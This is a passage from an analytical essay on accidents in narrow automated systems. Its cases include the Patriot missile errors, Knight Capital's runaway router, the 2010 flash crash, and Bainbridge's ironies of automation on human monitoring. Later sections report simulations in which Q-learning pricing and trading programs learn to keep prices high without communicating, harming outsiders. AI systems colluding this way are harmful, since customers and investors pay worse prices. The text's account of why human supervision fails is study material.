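Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. That seems right, and the evidence is unusually good because the warnings have dates, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. Ding also argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure, because the problem came from a gap between the users and the contractor, Raytheon. This is less convincing, since one more sentence in the February 21 message, telling crews to restart the computer every few hours, might have been enough to prevent it.

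Dhahran is consistent with Perrow's argument, since he expects preventable component failures to be far more common than system accidents. The clock error also doesn't explain the death toll of 28, which depended on where the Scud landed and how many soldiers were in the building.

Ding's main case studies are more mixed. Besides the Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, they include the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the plane was descending toward them, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. The display didn't show how fast a plane's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator during development, without success. But the computer may also have switched the airliner's track number and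 matched the old one to a Navy plane landing elsewhere. That looks like one of Perrow's unplanned interactions, though Ding replies that the software should at least have alerted the crew.

Ding also describes a success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software whose developers had worked closely with its users. When the software began to fail under the load, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single mission with lower stakes, and that the same approach may not suit nuclear command and control.

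### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply a similar outlook to AI in general. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity, which is almost the opposite of Perrow's meaning. They predict that AI will spread slowly through safety-critical work and remain under human control.

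"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the companies that develop and deploy AI should bear the main responsibility for preventing accidents. It argues that market forces will often give them enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill the gaps. It cites self-driving cars, where Waymo had both the strongest safety record and the most commercial success, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and fell behind. The paper lists many tools for preventing accidents, including fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires.

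Least privilege limits connections and authority, so the two views overlap here as well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important property of an AI system is its power to change its surroundings rather than its intelligence. They differ from Perrow mainly in trusting organizations to limit that power. Their argument excludes military AI, and therefore all of Ding's cases. They also accept that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, though they see that concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

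### What each view predicts

Either view could be stated so loosely that no disaster would refute it. People choose every connection, and all harm travels through some connection, so any disaster could count as evidence for both. The management view is testable only if it means that ordinary good practice would have prevented a disaster without changing what the system was connected to or allowed to do. The connections view is testable only if it means that someone who knew just the system's connections and authority could have roughly estimated the possible loss in advance.

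| | Connections view | Management view |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew beforehand | Nobody foresaw how the parts would interact, or the fault was minor | Someone knew of the fault or skipped a standard check |
| The same fault in two places | The loss depends on what each system can reach | The loss depends on how well people respond |
| Well-run organizations | They still have some large accidents | They avoid nearly all of them |
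| What works afterward | Removing links, adding slack, cutting authority | Better testing, faster repairs, clearer responsibility |

Both views could be partly right, because bad management might explain how often accidents happen while connections explain how large they get. If so, investigators would find many careless mistakes, but the size of a mistake would be a poor predictor of the size of the loss.

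Hindsight can distort evidence about what people knew before an accident. Perrow warns that investigators tend to blame the conditions they find at the scene without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked gas, and afterward called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

### Where the two views disagree

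For narrow systems, the most important disagreement is over what determines the size of the loss. Perrow would look at what surrounds a system, and Williams and Yampolskiy at the worst that someone could do with its controls. Ding's theory is mostly about why accidents happen, so it offers no clear way to predict their size. A defender of the management view could still argue that a quick response keeps losses small. That is plausible when damage builds up over days, as in the bottle factory, but much less so when it is done within seconds.

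Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can fully specify what a narrow system should do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes commands too literally to fail in minor uses long before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, people would soon stop using a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. But their own essay also describes Epic's single-purpose program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The Patriot's clock would likewise have passed any test that lasted only a few hours. Ding thinks that earlier contact with users would reveal more of these problems, but admits that users cannot anticipate everything. *Unsafe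 at any AUC* (2026), a paper on AI and past disasters, stresses that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, so testing the component alone may not be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic that people can step in. They believe that few real tasks require superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a tightly scoped tool for the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole. Wiener doubted that people would know in time that they needed to act. Dhahran supports his doubt, even though it is Ding's example, because the crew had days to restart the computer but nobody had clearly told them that they should.

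The last question is whether the harm stays in the domain where it starts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents from badly regulated AI to do most of their damage locally. Perrow worries that concentration puts more people and more dependent systems within reach of one failure. But he also reports that the many computer failures at the start of 2000 stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. AI agents might be less independent of one another than those computers were. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model could all fail in the same way, although there is little evidence of this so far from systems in use. The strongest evidence against the management view would be a case where one company's faulty system badly hurt other companies whose own systems were sound, because good management would not have protected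 them.

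## Speed: can people stop a narrow system in time?

On August 1, 2012, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. The program's only function was to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. Knight could have disconnected it at any time, and the program had no way to prevent that. But Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million, so the ability to stop a narrow system was not enough to prevent a large loss.

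### How the router went wrong

The fullest public account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and at least a tenth of that went through a router called SMARS. When SMARS received a customer's order (the "parent" order) from another part of Knight's system, it sent one or more "child" orders to wherever the shares were available.

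The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the router's code. Power Peg used a running count of the shares traded for each parent order to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was full. Knight did not retest it, presumably because nobody expected to use it again.

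Seven years later, Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part in a program the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag now marked orders as part of the exchange's program, but it would still start Power Peg on any server that had only the old code.

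Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. People therefore had a chance to catch the problem for almost an hour and a half before the faulty trading began.

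When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for every parent order, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were filled, but it had no link to pass this information to the router.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they undid the latest change, a sensible first response to many software faults, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This spread the fault to the rest of the router, because flagged orders kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers too.

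### What a minute cost

By the end, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

| | Total | Average over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | over 4 million | about 1,500 a second |
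| Shares traded | over 397 million | about 147,000 a second |
| Unwanted positions, long and short | about $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million a second |
| Eventual loss | over $460 million | about $10 million a minute |

On average, each customer order led to about 19,000 trades of roughly 100 shares. The pace probably varied and may well have risen after the failed repair. Knight also realized its loss on positions it had to get rid of, so $10 million a minute is a rough estimate of what delay cost, and nobody could have read that figure off a screen at the time.

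Even if someone had noticed the problem within a minute, taken three minutes to decide what to do, and needed one more to disconnect the router, Knight would have lost roughly $10 million a minute, or about $50 million in total.

Speed doesn't explain the other 40 minutes, though. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market open in an internal account, the 33 Account. That account held leftover positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display each account's limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind during heavy trading, which made some of its figures wrong. Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

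### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) had described this predicament almost thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on what happens to the operators of chemical plants and aircraft when engineers automate most of their work. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

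Automation also removes the practice people need for those tasks. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and operators who have only learned it in a classroom may never have understood it properly. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

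Operators who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.

Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

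An experiment from before Bainbridge's paper supports the point about monitoring. Wickens and Kessel found that people were better at detecting failures when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one, according to Strauch's 2017 review, also titled *Ironies of Automation*. Strauch, a retired employee of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved. They now occur in office work too. *AI and the ironies of automation* points out that companies have AI agents do the work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong.

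People can still be useful in emergencies. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers are too ready to treat variation in how people work as a liability, when procedures and automation would seldom succeed without that variation. At Three Mile Island, a person finally saw what was wrong, but it took about two hours.

Bainbridge's advice on emergencies depends on how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to shut the process down. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. People can shut it down by hand if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a dangerous failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

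By this standard, Knight should not have relied on a person to stop its order router. Stopping a router is safer than stopping an aircraft's engines, because at worst some customers' orders go unfilled or have to take another route.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot missile-defense system, whose clock error contributed to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991, is a harder test of Bainbridge's argument. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and an operator must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people.

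One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without alerting its crew. The Patriot crew fired, killing both people on board.

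The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the U.S. Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also knew little about other aircraft nearby, because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

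Accounts differ on whether a person decided to fire. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. The ministry's account is probably more reliable because its inquiry had the witness statements. If it is right, a human supervisor approved the launch, so human supervision did not prevent the harm.

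Psychologists call this kind of failure automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the bias in this case to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training didn't cover this.

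After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this precaution failed. Radar interference created a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, this was effectively an order to fire. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

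Both incidents fit Bainbridge's account closely. The Tornado's crew died because operators who needed time to build up a picture of the sky had one minute and a poor radio link. The F/A-18's pilot died because a supervisor didn't know or had forgotten what mode the machines were in. An Army general described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Some of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and a technical specialist on the Army's own investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

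The example is imperfect because the crews also had bad information. The computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the transponder system performed badly throughout the war. A well-rested expert would have seen the same false symbol and might have fired too.

The Patriot also fired on very few of the friendly aircraft that flew near it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system possibly millions of chances to make a mistake, so even a tiny error rate could have produced a few tragedies. The board judged the missile defense a substantial success because none of the attacking missiles did any damage, but it still recommended giving operators more control.

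More human control also has drawbacks. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so this effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. Hawley still thinks a large missile attack would require a high level of automation, because it could overwhelm human operators.

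A habit of trusting people over machines doesn't solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's similar Aegis system, whose training and staffing favor human judgment. The crew of the USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down the Iranian airliner even though the computer gave them correct data.

### The limit Knight was supposed to have

A Patriot crew that holds fire may die if the threat is real. Knight faced no such danger in stopping its router, so people who blame its managers have a strong reply to the argument about speed. They can argue that a simple automatic limit would have stopped the router long before a person could.

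American law already required one. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and all of it was in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before the accident. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives one of its aims as systematically limiting the financial exposure that such access creates. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) includes these requirements:

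- The broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole.
- They must reject orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates.
- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

The controls only have to be "reasonably designed" to do these things, and the rule doesn't set a specific threshold. According to a summary on Mondaq, SEC staff left the threshold to each broker's reasonable business judgment in 2014 guidance.

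Knight had controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router, and the fault was inside the router. One control limited an order's price to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were. Some trading groups had limits on their positions, but these didn't count outstanding orders.

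The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, which the router would have passed in less than a second at its average rate. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight knew how to connect one, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

How much a limit would have saved depends on how high Knight set it. A firm that handles a tenth of the country's share trading needs a high overall limit. If Knight's had been $500 million, the router would have reached it in about three and a half minutes, and a proportional loss would have been about $35 million, less than a tenth of what Knight actually lost.

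A better place for a check was the router's output. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check could have enforced the rule that Knight never buy or sell more shares for a customer than the customer had asked for, and it could have caught the fault on the first bad order.

Knight's loss was therefore avoidable, but the safeguard that would have worked was another program, not a human supervisor. Programs that enforce limits can also fail. Power Peg's running count was the right kind of limit, but Knight accidentally disabled it in 2005 and nobody noticed for seven years.

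### Was it just negligence?

The SEC thought Knight had been careless. When the firm assessed its controls in 2011, its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The certificate its chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that the executive didn't notice. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

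In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), John Allspaw, an engineer who specializes in running large websites, objected to treating the SEC's order as an explanation. He argued that a regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules require, and that this comparison doesn't show why people's choices made sense to them at the time. Workers often depart from procedures without causing an accident, so finding departures before an accident proves little. Allspaw also asked whether readers would think Knight so imprudent if the same events had cost it $1,000.

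This is a good objection to the findings about the emails and the missing double-check. Plenty of firms must have automatic messages that nobody reads and software installations that nobody reviews, and most never have a loss like Knight's $460 million in one morning. The objection is much weaker against the finding about the capital threshold. Before the accident, the rule already required a threshold that could block orders, so nobody needs hindsight to see that Knight should have had one.

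Allspaw's question about the $1,000 also shows that negligence can't explain the size of the loss. Failing to copy a file to one of eight servers could easily have cost $1,000, or nothing. The test-data blunder happened under much the same management less than a year earlier and cost about a sixtieth as much. The two incidents involved different systems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the size of a loss has little to do with the size of the mistake. Carelessness let the fault into the router and left the router without a working limit, but the loss grew so large because the router could commit the firm's money about 1,500 times a second without anyone's approval.

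This case is mixed evidence on whether narrowness limits harm. Having only one task did not limit the router's losses, because sending orders was enough to cause them. Nobody retested Power Peg in 2005, when a test could have revealed the broken count, even though a narrow system may be easy to test. But narrowness did make it unusually clear what counted as too much. Every customer's order included the right number of shares, so a safeguard would have been easy to specify. A system with a vaguer job, such as managing a pension fund's investments, has no such number to check against.

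Knight's trades also affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices and some better. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A limit on Knight's exposure would have reduced these effects as well as its own losses, because they came from one firm's orders. Such limits would help much less in an event like the flash crash of 2010, when many firms' programs were reacting to one another, because each firm could stay within its own limit while prices collapsed.

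## Market interaction: does the harm stay with the system that caused it?

Knight's router malfunctioned, but a market can also fail when every program in it works as designed. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of that in the next fifteen. Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared for a few minutes. No economic news explained the fall. The official account of this "flash crash" involves several kinds of narrow program but doesn't attribute the crash to a malfunction in any of them.

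### Selling at 9 percent of volume

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, published a joint report that October. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary. The trouble began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that let investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or guard against a fall in it. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company widely identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the value of shares it owned.

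The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes.

A busy market can usually absorb more sales, so tying sales to volume makes some sense, but high volume doesn't always mean that there are plenty of buyers. Many of the first to buy from the program were high-frequency traders, firms that use their own programs to buy and sell very quickly and try to hold little at any moment. They soon began to sell the contracts, largely to one another.

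| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated; the E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
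| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in individual securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 2:51 | The program finishes |

### How resales sped up the selling

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the process as a loop in which selling raised the trading volume and higher volume made the program sell faster. The strength of such a loop depends on how many times each contract changes hands.

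Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9 percent of that, or 900 contracts, in its first minute. If long-term investors buy and keep them, total volume rises only to 10,900, and the program sells 981 contracts in the next minute. If traders instead resell them so quickly that each contract changes hands 12 times within the minute, the same 900 contracts add 10,800 to the volume, and the program sells 1,872.

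| Contracts the program sells | Each changes hands once | 6 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Second minute | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| Third minute | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| Fourth minute | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | No limit |

If each contract changes hands *k* times, each contract of volume leads to 0.09 × *k* contracts of volume in the next minute. When *k* is below about 11, this number is less than one, so the selling rate levels off. Above that, the selling rate keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts. Testing the program in a market full of long-term buyers would not have shown this growth, because *k* depends on what other firms' programs do.

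But the loop can't be the whole explanation. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It then sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb rapid selling once enough buyers had returned.

### Why the buyers left

Just before the pause, only about $58 million of buy orders were waiting in the E-mini market, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The program still had more than $2 billion of contracts to sell.

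The crash reached individual shares partly through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the falling futures and sold the equivalent shares. This kind of trading is normally useful because it keeps prices in the two markets in line, but that afternoon it spread the selling from futures to shares.

Firms' own safety measures then made matters worse. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. During the pause, staff had to consider whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether they had missed news of a catastrophe. Some firms offered to buy fewer shares or offered worse prices, and others withdrew altogether. One firm withdrawing would have done no harm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had no real buyers left.

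Sell orders kept arriving, including many from small investors who had told their brokers to sell if a share fell below a certain price. The only bids left for some shares were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

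The exchanges canceled the trades that were at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half price was stuck with the sale. These investors had not chosen the fund company's program and had no way to stop it, so improving their own systems would hardly have helped. But the trillion-dollar figure greatly overstates the lasting damage, because over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, and most prices recovered by 3:00.

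This looks a lot like one of Perrow's normal accidents. An article in Nautilus makes the same comparison, describing modern markets as complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant. The fund company's management made an avoidable mistake, since the company had used a more careful method before, but that doesn't explain why one customer's poor choice of selling program could leave Accenture trading at a cent.

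### The dispute over the cause

High-frequency traders were obvious suspects. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined their role using confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding small positions, and labeled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They based this selection on trading in the three days before the crash, so what an account did on the day of the crash could not affect its label.

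They then compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, and this pattern did not change during the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Slower intermediaries normally bought as prices fell, but their pattern changed that afternoon.

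This is good evidence that the high-frequency programs did not malfunction. They may still have caused harm, because a habit of selling into a falling market might do little damage on a normal day and a lot when buyers are scarce. The records also left out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show when firms withdrew their offers to buy. The official report drew on an early version of the study, so the two are not independent.

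In 2015 American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. He had modified an ordinary trading program to place several very large sell orders and keep moving them so that almost none would go through. This is "spoofing", a way of making other traders think there are more sellers than there are. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had used the program on over 400 trading days. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program's orders on the day of the crash were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. The program changed them more than 81,000 times before canceling them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute or two before the steep fall began.

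Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention. The guilty plea doesn't settle how much the spoofing contributed to the crash, however. Fortune (2016) notes that the British judge in the extradition case had doubted his alleged role in it.

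Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation by reconstructing every waiting order to the millisecond. Sarao's orders sat several steps away from the current price, and on the days they sampled, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the price had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that the spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that a large sale in an already volatile market was enough to explain it. They can't rule out an effect on programs that watched for such distant orders, because the firms' code is secret.

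Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the fund company had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. This might have deepened the fall in futures, even though arbitrage had earlier helped spread it.

The large sale is the best-supported trigger. If the spoofing did contribute, the market was even more fragile than the official report suggests, since a single trader with a modified off-the-shelf program could help crash it.

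### Crashes that last less than two seconds

Much smaller crashes happen often. In a study published in 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices for cases where a price ticked up or down at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo reports that they found 18,520 such spikes and crashes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. An early version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), found that the statistical pattern of these events changed as their duration dropped below human reaction times. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that groups of competing programs were behaving in a way that markets with human traders do not.

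A recent recount gives a more ordinary explanation. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day in January, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. Even without those 444, the number almost doubled.

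Henrichs and colleagues found that prices tended to jump when few orders were waiting, often just after the market opened or closed. When traders cancel orders, they leave gaps between the remaining prices, and a fairly small trade can then move the price a long way. People can cause this as easily as programs can. The events were also short and isolated, which doesn't suggest a chain of programs reacting to one another. So the count is weak evidence of harmful interaction between machines, although it shows how often prices move too fast for anyone to step in.

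### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Programs can also harm outsiders without a crash. If rival sellers each use a program that learns to maximize profit, the programs may all learn to keep prices high.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market where a few firms repeatedly set prices. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for every action in every situation. The program first tries actions at random, adjusts their scores according to the profits that follow, and gradually settles on the highest-scoring ones. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than they would have under competition. When one undercut the others, the rest cut their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

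Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when they compete and $150 a day when both charge a high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns $200 for one day, but the other shop then cuts its price too, and both earn $100 a day for the next three days. Undercutting therefore earns $500 over four days, while keeping the price high earns $600. A program that tries both often enough can learn to keep its price high, even if it has no information that the other shop exists.

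The result held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of firms or gave them different costs. A company that tested one of these programs in isolation would find nothing wrong with it, because the high prices depend on how the rivals' programs respond.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended the idea to financial markets. In their simulation, several speculators receive private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on this information moves the price and reduces everyone's profit, so the group would earn the most if everyone traded less heavily. The speculators were Q-learning programs whose only inputs were the previous price and the asset's previous and current value. The programs again learned to earn more than they would have under competition, in one of two ways depending on the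 market.

In markets where prices carry clear information, trading programs trade cautiously as long as the last price suggests that the others did too. If the price moves sharply, they all trade aggressively for a while before becoming cautious again. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In noisier markets, a program can't infer its rivals' trades from the price, but it may still mistakenly learn to avoid aggressive trading. If an aggressive strategy performs poorly by chance, the program gives it a low score and stops using it, so the score is never corrected. A score inflated by good luck is soon corrected, because the program keeps using the strategy. Over time, the program discards too many aggressive strategies. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Even unsophisticated programs can therefore do this kind of harm.

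Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper reports no agreement, communication or intent. This objection to the word is reasonable, and it matters in court because competition law mostly depends on communication or shared intent. But other investors get worse prices whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

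A bigger weakness is that the experiments are simulations in which a few similar programs meet repeatedly in a simplified market. Real traders face many different rivals, and new ones can enter when profits are high. Pricing algorithms may also have benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes some evidence that they make rents fall faster in a downturn, and some models in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut one another. The experiments show that well-behaved narrow systems can jointly harm outsiders, but not how often they do. The question is becoming more practical. Dou and colleagues report that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading and that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses this kind of learning.

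### The crypto liquidations of October 10, 2025

The cryptocurrency crash of October 10, 2025 shared some features with the 2010 crash. Prices dropped after President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had bought with borrowed money, and when such a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange's software automatically sells the position to protect the lender. Those sales pushed prices down further, triggering more sales. In about a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions.

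The loop resembles the one in the flash crash, except that falling prices, rather than rising volume, drove the selling. Each liquidation program did its one job. Some exchanges also ran short of money to cover the losses and made up the difference by closing other traders' profitable positions.

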